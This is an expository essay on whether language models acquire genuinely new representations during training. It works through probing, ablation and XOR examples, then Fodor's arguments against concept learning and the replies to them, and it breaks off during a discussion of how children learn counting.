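# Whether language models acquire genuinely new representational resources during training

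## What counts as a new representational resource

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Engineers start it from random numbers and train it on an enormous body of writing. The trained model handles grammar, recalls facts and works through problems. Training either created the model's representations or selected, strengthened and recombined what the network already had.

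Whether language models acquire new representational resources during training depends on what "new" means. A learner may become able to express something it previously could not express in any way. It may extract a quantity that was only implicit in its inputs and make it available to later steps. Or it may combine steps it already had into a routine. People call all three new, so the same experiment can be evidence for the creation of new resources under one definition and against it under another. The answer also depends on the baseline, since it is much easier for a resource to be new relative to a random network than relative to everything such a network could ever compute.

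A *representational resource* is anything a system can use to stand for something: a concept, a feature, a symbol, or a format for combining these. A *primitive* is a representation that contains no other representations from the same system. *Recombination* makes a representation or procedure by putting existing ones together.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a stack of layers made of units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. These outputs, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

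Training sets a language model's weights, and *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how this usually works. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining repeats this step a vast number of times and produces the base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then adapts the base model through imitation of example answers or through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and a researcher can load any of them to examine the model's internal workings.

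What the researcher finds there is lists of numbers. The activations at one layer form a vector, a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and much current work assumes that properties of the input correspond to directions in that space. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write this "linear representation hypothesis" as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

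Here f(x) is the vector for the text x, each a is a direction, and each z(x) measures how strongly one feature is present, for example how much the text is about cats. The number of features M can far exceed the number of dimensions because any one text involves only a few features.

A layer cannot necessarily make immediate use of a feature stored in the activations it receives, because it starts by taking weighted sums of them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions, and linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover each feature. If at most k of m features are active at a time, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough when any kind of decoder is allowed. Decoding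 by weighted sums requires more neurons, although the number of features that fit still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### From correlation to representation

Machine-learning papers often call any activation a representation. That usage makes the question trivial, because even a random network is then full of representations and training changes nearly all of them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that the word then means only a causal step between input and output. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, which opens a journal issue on representation in brains and AI, report "a marked lack of agreement" about the term across fields. Philosophers who write on language models have nonetheless settled on a fairly stable core meaning.

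According to Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), an activation pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the pattern can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Millière and Buckner apply similar tests to grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", which requires it to keep track of the plural subject "keys" past the singular noun "cabinet".

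To test for information, a researcher trains a probe: a small classifier that takes activations from a frozen model and predicts a label, here singular or plural. A linear probe uses only weighted sums. High accuracy on fresh sentences shows that the activations carry the information, and Harding makes the link exact. The mutual information between a property Z and an activation h is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

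that is, the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows h. A probe's expected loss cannot fall below H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees a certain amount of information.

However, the raw text already holds all the information, in this sense, that any layer could. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) appeals to the data-processing inequality, a theorem by which no function of a sentence can carry more information about the sentence's properties than the sentence itself does. Training can at most preserve that information and make it easier to use. A powerful enough probe may also do the extraction itself, and the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns that complex probes risk finding features the network does not use.

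Researchers guard against this in several ways. They compare a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task that it could solve only by memorising. *Pareto Probing* (2020) weighs accuracy against the probe's complexity and includes random vectors as a comparison. *Conditional probing* (2021) counts only what a representation adds to a baseline that the probe also receives. These methods measure how easily a probe can read information from a representation, which training can change.

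Even a good probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Researchers can test this with ablation, in which they remove information about grammatical number from the activations, change as little else as possible, and check the output. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which this directly impaired subject–verb agreement. Harding explains why a clean ablation is hard. Researchers don't know in advance how the later layers decode number, so the edit has to reduce the information for every plausible decoder. The edit may also disturb other properties carried by the same vector, so a drop in performance after a crude edit is only weak evidence that the model uses the number information.

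The disputed criterion is that a representation must be capable of error. Suppose a model produces a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe reads "plural" from the activations, and shifting them towards "singular" corrects the verb, then a wrong internal value apparently caused the mistake. Yetman nevertheless drops the criterion, because accuracy does not explain success without an account of how the system uses the representation. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right is good enough for a driver who keeps to the highways, while a driver who lines up the compass backwards will reliably go astray even with a correct map. Yetman instead requires that the information support robust behaviour across changing conditions. A look-up table fails that test because it covers only the cases it lists, as when a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 ×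 12.

Millière and Buckner keep the criterion that a representation must be capable of being wrong, because they argue that a state that can't be wrong is just another cause. They define correctness by the state's function, meaning what a history of learning selected it to do. This nearly settles the comparison between a trained network and one with random weights. The random network has no history of learning, so on this view it represents nothing, whatever its units correlate with.

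In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea argues that NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to turn English spelling into pronunciation, had no representations until it was trained. Its hidden units, those between input and output, carried many kinds of correlational information from the outset, but this was not yet representation. After training, their joint activity fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants, and the output layer used the difference. Shea applies two rival theories of content and finds that both support his conclusion. Anyone who accepts it will count the first representation in any network as new almost by definition, so comparisons between two stages of a trained network are more interesting.

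Some researchers would rather avoid the word "representation". Krakauer and Ramsey, whose article Sprevak and Fallon summarise, argue that explanations of the brain in terms of "causal mediators" can do as well as explanations in terms of representations. By contrast, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey informational, causal, structural and function-based theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy key conditions from them. The question about training can be asked in either vocabulary, since one can also ask whether training added a mediator or rearranged the old ones.

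### Three senses of "new"

Training adds *new expressive power* if it lets the system represent or compute something that no combination of its earlier resources could. This is the strictest sense of "new", and the philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that learning can produce anything new in this sense.

Training adds a *new explicit variable* if the network comes to encode a quantity in a form that its later parts can use, when they could not before. The quantity may already have been implicit in the input, as the subject's grammatical number is implicit in "the keys to the cabinet".

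Training adds a *new composition* if it joins existing steps or representations into a reusable whole. For example, a model that can already add single digits and carry a one might learn to combine these steps into column addition.

An increase in expressive power that comes from a network's architecture is easy to mistake for a new explicit variable learned in training. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that attention heads, the components that compare tokens with one another, increase a network's expressive power by making accessible what was implicit in the distances between vectors. This gain comes from the architecture and is there before training begins, since Mallory is comparing networks that have attention heads with recurrent networks, an older design with no operation for comparing vectors in this way.

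A more basic worry is that the difference between "primitive" and "combination" may lie only in how an analyst chooses to describe a network, not in the network itself. Peng and colleagues give some reason to think the difference is real. They prove that if the linear representation hypothesis holds, and the features occur in rich enough combinations, there is only one economical way to break the activations into features. Any smaller set of directions that still describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many directions at once for some inputs.

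One test of the idea used sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of about 4,000 reappeared in every larger dictionary, up to about 131,000. This is considerable stability, but the other 30% were missing from at least one larger dictionary, and earlier work had found that changing only the random seed alters which features the tool finds. The test also used finished models, so it can't show when in training the supposed atoms appeared.

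A direction that a probe can read cleanly can also be a composite rather than a primitive. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* examines a model trained on the game Othello, in which linear probes can read the state of the board. The probes' directions factor into vectors for squares, vectors for colours and a matrix that binds the two. The direction for "a black disc on d3" is therefore composed of parts that are also used for other squares and other discs.

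### New compared with what

Research on training uses four baselines to judge whether a resource is new. The random initial weights are the most lenient, because almost any orderly structure looks new compared with them. An earlier checkpoint isolates the effect of one stretch of training. For post-training, the natural baseline is the base model. The strictest baseline is everything the architecture could express under any setting of its weights. Training never adds expressive power by this standard, because it only moves the weights from one available setting to another.

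*Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) describes geometrically how novelty depends on a baseline. A learner's present concepts are directions, and C is the space of all their weighted sums. Any experience splits into a part inside C and a residual outside it. If C is the horizontal axis of a plane, the experience (3, 4) leaves the residual (0, 4), which no weighted sum of horizontal concepts can express. On this account, the learner should add a direction only when the squared residuals it would remove add up to more than a fixed penalty for complexity. A second experience, (1, 2), leaves (0, 2), so the learner should add a vertical direction if the penalty is less than 16 + 4 = 20.

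The vertical direction is new relative to C but not relative to the plane, which was part of the set-up from the start. Amornbunchornvej does not claim that language models learn by this rule, and the geometry is not evidence that they do.

### XOR, worked through

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits a and b is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of university course notes, calls it the simplest Boolean function that a single-layer perceptron, a network without hidden units, cannot compute. To prove that it cannot, suppose some weighted sum w₁a + w₂b + c is positive when XOR is 1, and zero or negative when XOR is 0.

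- The two cases with XOR = 1 require w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0. Together these give w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0.
- The two cases with XOR = 0 require c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0. Together these give w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0.

Both totals cannot hold, so no such weights exist. Now add one hidden unit, h = max(0, a + b − 1), which stays at zero unless both bits are 1. XOR becomes a plain weighted sum, a + b − 2h:

| a | b | h = max(0, a + b − 1) | a + b − 2h | XOR |
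|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best linear estimate of XOR from a and b is one half in all four cases, so it can't tell them apart. The hidden unit h supplies the missing direction. *Breaking Through*, a later chapter of the same notes, concludes more generally that "hidden layers learn new representations". Whether XOR counts as new here depends on the question being asked.

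A network learning XOR might go through three stages. At the start, its hidden unit h computes max(0, 0.3a + 0.2b + 0.1). This is positive in all four cases, so h is just another weighted sum of a and b, and a linear output cannot compute XOR from it. By a middle checkpoint, h has become max(0, a + b − 1), but the output does not use it yet. By the end, the output computes a + b − 2h, which equals XOR.

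Relative to the random start, XOR is a new explicit variable at the middle checkpoint, because a later layer could now read it. Nothing reads it yet, so by Harding's criterion of use the network does not represent XOR at that point. The last stage adds a composition by joining a, b and h, which were already present, into a working calculation. Relative to the middle checkpoint, this stage makes no new variable readable.

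Whether training adds expressive power depends on what counts as an earlier resource. If the earlier resources are only a, b and their weighted sums, no combination of them gives XOR, so the gain is real. If they also include a hidden unit with adjustable weights, XOR was expressible from the start and training merely found it. The random baseline also depends partly on luck, because a unit that happened to start as max(0, a − b) would make XOR readable before any training, as b − a + 2·max(0, a − b). Large random layers tend to contain units of this sort.

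If the finished network is then used as a base model and fine-tuned to report whether a and b agree, only the output weights have to change, because the answer is 1 − a − b + 2h. A behavioural test would show a new ability, even though the hidden unit would be doing exactly what it did before.

The same ambiguity appears in full-sized models. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) trained linear probes on Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B, using statements about the locations of cities. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and each appeared in a plain and a negated form. The probes could read "begins with Alice" XOR "is negated" almost perfectly, along with every other XOR Marks tried, although the model has no obvious use for these XORs. When two cleanly separated features are linearly readable, a linear probe can also read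 their AND and OR without further computation by the model. The model must compute something extra for a linear probe to read their XOR.

One commenter's explanation was interference. If the model encodes one feature slightly differently whenever the other is present, a probe can recover the XOR from the difference. The XOR would then be a readable by-product that the model doesn't use. Marks's probes cannot rule this out, because they test what the activations contain and not whether the model uses it.

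Different kinds of evidence therefore answer different parts of the question. Proofs about an architecture establish what it could ever express. Behavioural tests before and after training can show that an ability has appeared, but not whether it comes from a new part or a new use of an old one. Probes at successive checkpoints can show when a variable becomes readable, and ablation can show whether the model relies on it. To show that a composition is new, a researcher has to find its parts already working at an earlier stage and then show that later training joined them.

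## Fodor's argument that learning cannot add new concepts, and the replies

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for more than thirty years that learning cannot give a mind a concept it could not already form. He was writing about people, but his reasoning applies to any system that learns from data. Rule and Piantadosi (2025) distinguish three versions of his argument in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*. In 1975 Fodor denied that learning can increase expressive power, in 1981 he denied that people learn most ordinary concepts, and in 2008 he denied that anyone can learn any concept at all.

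### Learning as hypothesis testing

Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) starts from the idea that people think in an inner code whose symbols are concepts. Fodor asked how anyone could learn a new one. He thought the only rational way to get a concept from experience was to form a hypothesis about what the concept covers and test it against examples. A bump on the head might also leave someone with a new concept, but Fodor did not count this as learning because the bump would not be evidence for anything.

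Psychologists' experiments on concept learning illustrate Fodor's argument. Suppose a learner finds out that a small blue square and a large red square are each a "dax", but a large blue square isn't. The hypothesis SMALL fails on the large red square and RED fails on the small blue one (capitals mark concepts), but SMALL OR RED fits all three. The learner now knows which things are daxes, but to test SMALL OR RED, the learner must already have been able to think it, using SMALL, RED and OR. Fodor concluded that such experiments study only "belief fixation", in which a learner forms a new belief about a concept that was available all along.

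Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows the same limit. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(h) × P(d | h) / P(d)

Data can raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis, but a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. This kind of inference changes the probabilities of hypotheses already under consideration and never adds a new one.

Fodor used this to argue that no learner can gain expressive power. If the new concept is a combination of concepts the learner already has, as LIFT(x, y) might be short for CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP)), the learner could already express it. If it is a new primitive, the learner can test it only by forming a hypothesis with the same content, and no combination of the old concepts has that content. Rule and Piantadosi compare the inner code to Python, because no program written in Python enables Python to express something it could not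 express before.

This version leaves room for new compositions, although Fodor was unclear in 1975 about whether forming one counts as learning a concept.

### From primitive concepts to all concepts

By 1981 Fodor was asking how many concepts are primitive. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, sets out the resulting argument in three premises:

1. All learning consists in confirming hypotheses.
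2. A learner can build hypotheses only by logical construction from concepts that are already available.
3. Most concepts behind simple words, such as "dog", are not logical constructions from other concepts.

It follows that most of these concepts are not learned. Carey counts more than 500,000 such words in English, and the view that virtually all of the concepts they express are innate is called Mad Dog Nativism.

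Fodor's evidence was mainly for the third premise. Philosophers and linguists had repeatedly failed to define ordinary words in simpler terms. Prototypes, or typical examples, did not help, because they do not combine as concepts do. Nobody can work out the typical brown cow from the typical brown thing and the typical cow. Fodor inferred that most word-sized concepts are primitive and that experience triggers them without being evidence for them. He was uneasy about this conclusion and wrote, "I am not convinced myself". He also allowed that people might learn complex concepts. A learner might at first have a combination available only as a hypothesis, and be able to use it in memory and reasoning only after confirming it.

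According to Cowie's *Mad Dog Nativism*, Fodor retracted his radical nativism in a 1998 book. He still denied that people learn concepts, and at a 2005 symposium, transcribed in Niyogi and Snedeker's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), he dropped the premise that most concepts are primitive. He argued that even if BACHELOR simply means UNMARRIED MAN, a person learning it would have to confirm that "bachelor" expresses the property of being an unmarried man. Anyone who can think about that property already has the concept, so the person can't learn it. Fodor made the same argument about GREEN OR TRIANGULAR in his 2008 book *LOT 2*, and declared that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused".

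Fodor did not conclude that all concepts are innate. In 2008 he suggested that people learn a stereotype from examples, and that the brain then jumps from the stereotype to a concept. He did not count this jump as learning, because he regarded it as a biological process that involves no reasoning.

The charge of circularity is the weakest part of the 2008 version. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) describe a dancer who watches classmates practise an eight-part Scottish country dance. She forms a description of the sequence and corrects it as she watches again, until only one move is missing, which she identifies on the last viewing. She has all the evidence for the full description before she first puts it together, so she did not need the finished concept in order to learn it. Margolis and Laurence also argue that learning often involves no hypothesis at all. Someone who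 has the concepts BLACK and SWAN and sees a black swan for the first time will immediately form BLACK SWAN.

These replies show only that a learner can combine existing concepts in new ways, since the dancer already had concepts for the separate moves. They do not refute Fodor's 1975 claim about expressive power. Refuting it would require a case in which a learner acquires a new primitive concept. Carey argues that there are such cases. In one, children come to understand whole numbers through a process she calls bootstrapping. She also points out that an animal can develop a lasting aversion to a new food after being sick once, without comparing any hypotheses.

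Critics of Fodor need not believe that the mind starts out blank. Laurence and Margolis (2024) reject Fodor's argument in *The Building Blocks of Thought* but still hold that many concepts are innate or come from specialised learning mechanisms.

### Training as the choice of a weight setting

Rule and Piantadosi explain how Fodor's argument applies even to neural networks, which may seem to be counterexamples because nobody supplies them with a list of hypotheses. A network's architecture fixes a space of possible weight settings, and each setting amounts to a hypothesis about how to get from inputs to outputs. Training uses data to move from one setting to another but does not change which settings are possible. *Rationalism, Empiricism and Nativism -2* (2014), a post on a linguistics blog, extends the point to all existing theories of induction, arguing that each describes how a learner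 selects from a space of possible beliefs given in advance.

In the XOR example, the hidden unit's final calculation, max(0, a + b − 1), was available in this sense before the first training step, but nothing in the network represented it until training produced it. The dax learner has to think SMALL OR RED in order to test it, whereas a network has only one weight setting at a time. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and then adjusts the weights. An engineer can describe the whole space of settings, but the network doesn't represent that space. Fodor's circularity argument therefore doesn't apply to the network, although the 1975 limit on expressive power does.

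Alan Turing raised a similar puzzle in 1950. He asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules already determine how it will respond to anything that happens to it. He answered that learning changes only the less fundamental rules, while others stay fixed. In a language model, training changes the weights but not the architecture or the training algorithm.

Some networks add hidden units as they learn, which enlarges the space of settings. A defender of Fodor can reply that the original space already includes every network size the growth rule allows. This reply works for any learner whose rules can be written down, which suggests that the limit depends more on what we count as the original space than on learning.

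### Fodor's dilemma for connectionism

Fodor also argued against connectionism, the view that networks of simple units can explain thinking. Connectionists usually hold that representations are distributed, meaning that a pattern of activity across many units, rather than any single unit, stands for something. Fodor asked what these representations are distributed over. If they are distributed over neurons, he argued, then connectionism only describes how brains implement representations, and every theory of the mind needs some implementation. If they are distributed over other representations, then connectionism is the old project of building concepts out of simpler ones, which Fodor thought had failed.

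Shea replies with another possibility, that representations can be distributed over units that carry information without representing anything. One network for classifying colours has 96 input units, which encode light readings at 12 wavelengths as eight-digit binary numbers. Each unit holds one digit, and it is hard to say what that digit represents on its own. The units are still part of a psychological explanation, because learning depends on how their activity correlates with colours.

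Shea's main example of how training can build representations from such units is NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its error signal concerned only speech sounds, but its hidden layer came to distinguish vowels from consonants as a useful intermediate step.

Shea explains this change causally. Patterns of letters correlate with speech sounds, errors change the connections, and the hidden units come to respond differently to vowels and consonants. The network does not infer what a vowel is from representations it already has. Its input units represent letters, but the letters cause the right hidden pattern to appear without defining VOWEL. By contrast, an explanation of how someone learns that daxes are small or red has to mention the content of the learner's hypotheses and the evidence for them. Shea thinks Fodor wrongly assumed that every psychological explanation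 of a new representation must be of this content-based kind. *Are most of our concepts innate?* (Kaye 1993) had already suggested something similar, that a concept can be primitive at one level of explanation while a person acquires the lower-level conditions that produce it.

The two theories of content that Shea applies to NETtalk give different reasons why its hidden layer represents vowels. According to Fodor's own theory, an internal state means "vowel" if it tends to occur when there is a vowel, and if its links with other things depend on this link but not the other way round. After training, the hidden vowel pattern also correlates with certain letter shapes. Shea argues that this correlation depends on the one with vowels, because the network would not have come to respond to the shapes if vowels had not been useful for choosing the right sound. There is no reason to think that this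 dependence exists before training. According to Shea's "infotel semantics", a state's content is determined by the correlation that explains why training made the system behave as it does, which for the hidden pattern is again its correlation with vowels.

A defender of Fodor might call this process triggering. Shea answers with a theory of how babies learn to recognise faces. Newborns tend to look at anything with roughly the layout of a face, which gives a second system the input it needs to learn individual faces. If seeing John merely triggered an innate ability to recognise John, it would be a coincidence that the trigger had to be John himself. If the baby learns the ability, John is obviously needed, because the baby extracts the features of his face from the sight of it.

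NETtalk clearly gained a new explicit variable, because the output layer could now use a distinction that was only implicit in the spelling. Whether it gained expressive power depends on what the trained network is compared with. It gained power over the untrained hidden layer, which on Shea's view had no representations that could be combined to express VOWEL. It gained none over the full range of what the network could compute, because the weight settings that distinguish vowels from consonants were available from the start. Fodor could accept Shea's whole account and say that NETtalk acquired a representation without learning it, much as he said of the brain's jump from stereotypes to concepts. He would keep his claim about learning but concede that experience can give a system a representation it did not previously have, which is the question for language models.

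### The 2022 tests of Fodor's conditions

Researchers can test Fodor's other option, that some representations in a network consist of other representations. Lovering and Pavlick did so with five image-recognition networks in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), using conditions on concepts from Fodor's 1998 book. Their artificial images fell into 18 classes with made-up names, each defined by a shape, a layout and a type of edge. A "blick", for example, consisted of rectangles in a horizontal layout with clean edges.

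The networks passed most of the tests. They named about 98% of the images correctly, even though the test images differed only in the features that define the classes. A probe trained to read the layout from a few classes could usually read it in classes it had not seen, which suggests that the networks represent "horizontal" the same way in different combinations. Lovering and Pavlick could also remove the layout from the activations while leaving the shape and edges largely readable.

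In the test of causality, the researchers removed information about layout from the networks' representations. The classifiers should then have had to guess between classes that differ only in layout, but they did far better than chance. The networks may have represented "blick" as a symbol of its own, alongside its parts, and used only that symbol to choose a name. Or the method of removal may have been too crude. It deleted only the most prominent direction that a linear probe could find, and more powerful methods had appeared by the time the paper came out. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the parts caused the networks' answers.

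The tests are now mainly of historical interest for language models, and they compared finished networks rather than following any through training. Lovering and Pavlick also omitted the condition that matters most here, that people learn "quite a lot" of their concepts, because they thought few people would deny that modern models learn concepts. Fodor himself required this condition by 1998.

### Universal computation and limited minds

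Rule and Piantadosi challenge the assumption that a mind can gain expressive power. A system is Turing-universal if it can carry out every possible computation, given enough time and memory. Even a very simple system can be universal. Rule 110, for example, is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours' colours, and it can carry out any computation if given the right starting row. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal too, because people can learn universal systems and reason about them. If concepts are computations, a universal mind can already express every possible concept, so neither learning nor surgery could add to its expressive power.

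Rule and Piantadosi agree with Fodor (1975) that learning cannot increase expressive power. Fodor inferred that people do not really learn new concepts, whereas Rule and Piantadosi infer that concept learning must be something other than a gain in expressive power.

Their argument depends on treating concepts only as computations. On Fodor's theory of content, DOG means what it does partly because dogs cause people to think it, and no amount of computing power supplies that causal link. The argument also may not apply to a given language model, since whether the model is universal depends on the formal limits of its architecture.

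Rule and Piantadosi also use universality to answer the premise that most word-sized concepts have no parts. A text file consists of bits, not smaller text files. Similarly, CARBURETTOR might be a complex arrangement of simpler computations without containing any simpler concepts. Fodor could answer that this only describes how the mind implements the concept, as he did when connectionists appealed to neurons. Rule and Piantadosi respond that a mind could form and test hypotheses made from these simpler computations, in which case the computations are part of how it learns.

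Rule and Piantadosi think learning can increase expressive power in real minds, which have limited time and memory. They imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it cannot express a concept that takes six. But it can build two chunks of three symbols each and name them. It can then express a six-symbol concept by combining the two names.

Some arithmetic shows how much this mind gains. Suppose that it has six primitives, a to f, and that combining them means writing them in a row. With a limit of five it can form 6 + 6² + 6³ + 6⁴ + 6⁵ = 9,330 sequences. It then names X = abc and Y = def:

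| | Before chunking | After chunking |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols available | a, b, c, d, e, f | a, b, c, d, e, f, X, Y |
| Symbols needed for abcdef | 6 (too many) | 2 (XY) |
| Symbols needed for fedcba | 6 (too many) | 6 (too many) |
| Longest sequence of primitives it can express | 5 | 15 (for example XYXYX) |
| Number of different sequences it can express | 9,330 | 37,030 |

The last figure counts a sequence only once if the mind can write it in two ways, such as X and abc. The number of sequences the mind can write roughly quadruples, but of the 6⁶ = 46,656 sequences of exactly six primitives, it gains only the 1,724 that contain abc or def. The mind therefore has to choose its chunks well, and Rule and Piantadosi point to computer models that learn from data which combinations are worth naming.

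Chunking produces new compositions. It also adds expressive power if the mind's limits are part of the definition of what it can express. Fodor had already granted in 1975 that learning a natural language can help people in much this way, but he thought memory limits were theoretically uninteresting and considered minds without them. That idealisation is hard to justify for a language model, whose fixed number of layers limits how much computation it can do before producing each token. Replacing three steps with one could let it do a calculation it couldn't do before. The comparison is inexact, though, because the imaginary mind gets extra storage for X and Y, while a network has to fit each new chunk into its existing weights.

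### Semantic and functioning expressive power

In the most careful defence of Fodor's position, *Innate and Learned*, Rey (2014) accepts nearly all of these examples. Rey distinguishes semantic expressive power, which covers everything a system could in principle express with its primitives and logic, from functioning psychological expressive power, which covers what it can actually use. Learning can increase functioning power without changing semantic power, so Rey can say that concepts are both innate and often learned. The five-symbol mind could always have expressed abcdef in principle, and chunking made the concept usable.

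Rey makes a related distinction between possessing a concept and manifesting it. A person possesses a concept if some process of development could end with the person using it, and manifests it if the person can use it now. Carey calls this notion of possession "unproblematic, but empty". Even Fodor's opponents would have to say that people who end up thinking about quarks possessed QUARK at birth, since everyone agrees that those people were capable of developing that way. Carey adds that only manifest concepts can play a part in learning, because a learner cannot build anything from a concept that isn't available yet.

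Rule and Piantadosi suspect that the dispute is merely verbal. They borrow a test from the philosopher David Chalmers, which is to ban the disputed words, here "innate" and "possess", and see whether any disagreement is left. Without those words, both sides can say that the child was able to develop the thought but had not yet developed it.

Semantic expressive power is, however, a meaningful notion for neural networks. The XOR proof showed that networks with a hidden unit have more of it than networks without one. But all checkpoints of a given model, from random initialization to the end of training, have the same architecture and therefore the same semantic expressive power. Any difference in expressive power between them is in functioning expressive power.

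Rule and Piantadosi propose to measure such differences by degree. Let T(c) be the total information needed to specify a concept c, and let R(c) be the information a learner must still get from its environment to represent c. The degree to which the learner possesses c is T(c) − R(c). They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains roughly 587,000 bits of information. If a program has only an ordinary keyboard, the typist must supply nearly all of these bits. A second program also has 19 unlabelled buttons that each insert one chapter, so its user only has to supply the right order, which takes log₂(19!) ≈ 57 bits. Both programs can display any text, so they have the same semantic expressive power, but the second possesses almost all of *The Hobbit* and the first almost none.

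By this measure, training adds to what a model possesses whenever the model needs less information than before from a prompt or further examples to represent the same thing. The measure is hard to apply because the value of T(c) depends partly on the language used to describe c, and Rule and Piantadosi don't calculate it for any human concept.

Rey also argues from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". Since any finite set of observations fits infinitely many hypotheses, Rey concludes that a child who arrives at the right concept must be selecting among hypotheses the child can already express. The puzzle shows that a learner needs some bias towards certain conclusions,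 but not that the learner has to represent the alternatives. A network's architecture, initial weights and training algorithm make some solutions easier to reach than others, even if nothing in the network represents the solutions it never reaches.

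## Conceptual change in children, and attempts to look for it in language models

Carey offers indigo buntings, like animals' food aversions, as a counterexample to Fodor's view of learning. These songbirds migrate by the stars. In Carey's account, a nestling watches the night sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the centre of rotation. In planetarium experiments, nestlings that saw the sky turn around an arbitrarily chosen point later steered as if that point marked north. A bunting with this strong learning bias could therefore learn any of a very large number of star patterns without representing the alternatives beforehand.

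Carey regards the bunting's learning as an easy case, because the bird already has a use for a representation of north and only has to learn which stars indicate it. Similarly, someone who meets a kangaroo for the first time can form the concept KANGAROO at once, because people already have general assumptions about kinds of animals. Learning is harder when the learner also has to develop a use for the new representation. Carey's main example of this is how children come to understand whole numbers.

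Carey, in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, defends three theses. Infants start with some innate concepts, such as OBJECT and AGENT, as well as sensations. Development then includes discontinuities, in which a child acquires a system of concepts that can express things the earlier system could not. Children overcome these discontinuities through a learning process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

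### Carey's test for a discontinuity

To establish a discontinuity, a researcher has to describe two successive systems of concepts, CS1 and CS2, including what form each system's symbols take, what they refer to and what the child can compute with them. The descriptions should show that CS2 can express something CS1 cannot. This is new expressive power in the strict sense, but only relative to the concepts the child could use before, not to everything a human brain could ever come to represent.

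Carey also expects a discontinuity to show in children's behaviour. CS2 should be hard to learn, and children should at first interpret its words in terms of CS1. Each child should also answer consistently with one system or the other across many tasks. This consistency matters because a child can fail any single task for an irrelevant reason, such as a memory lapse.

Fractions are one of Carey's examples. Children who have learned to count take "number" to mean "counting number", and in those terms it makes no sense to ask which number comes after a half. Whether a child thinks there are numbers between 0 and 1 predicts whether the child can put fractions in order and whether the child thinks that halving a number repeatedly will eventually give 0. According to Carey, half of the American students who take the SAT, a university entrance exam, still do not understand fractions and decimals.

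Sometimes a new system of concepts replaces the old one instead of extending it. Many children insist that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. Carey argues that they have a single concept of heaviness where adults have separate concepts of weight and density, so neither group can translate its beliefs exactly into the other's terms.

### Number before counting

Infants have two systems that carry information about number. One tracks small sets by keeping a separate symbol in memory for each object, up to a limit of three. Infants who watch crackers go into two buckets can use this system to decide which bucket to crawl to. The other represents the approximate size of a set by a quantity in the brain, perhaps the firing rate of some neurons, that grows with the number of things. How well it distinguishes two sets depends on the ratio of their sizes. Young preschoolers can tell 3 from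 4 or 4 from 5, but not 10 from 11. Toddlers also get some information about number from grammar, which distinguishes one thing from several.

| System | What represents a set of three | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking small sets | Three symbols, one per object | Three objects in infancy, and no symbol for the number itself |
| Approximate magnitude | One quantity that grows with the size of the set | No exact values, so no exact "one more" |
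| Grammar | A plural, or in some languages a special form for three | No exact values above three |
| Counting | The word "three" | The end of the child's count list |

None of the first three systems can represent exactly seven. Studies of people without a count list support this description. The Pirahã of Amazonia have no counting words, and some deaf people grow up with only home-made signs. Neither group shows evidence of a number system beyond these three.

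### How children learn what counting means

In the give-a-number task, an experimenter asks a child for a certain number of objects and sees how many the child hands over. American middle-class children can recite the count list and point to objects one by one soon after their second birthday. They need another year and a half to two years to learn that counting this way gives the number of objects.

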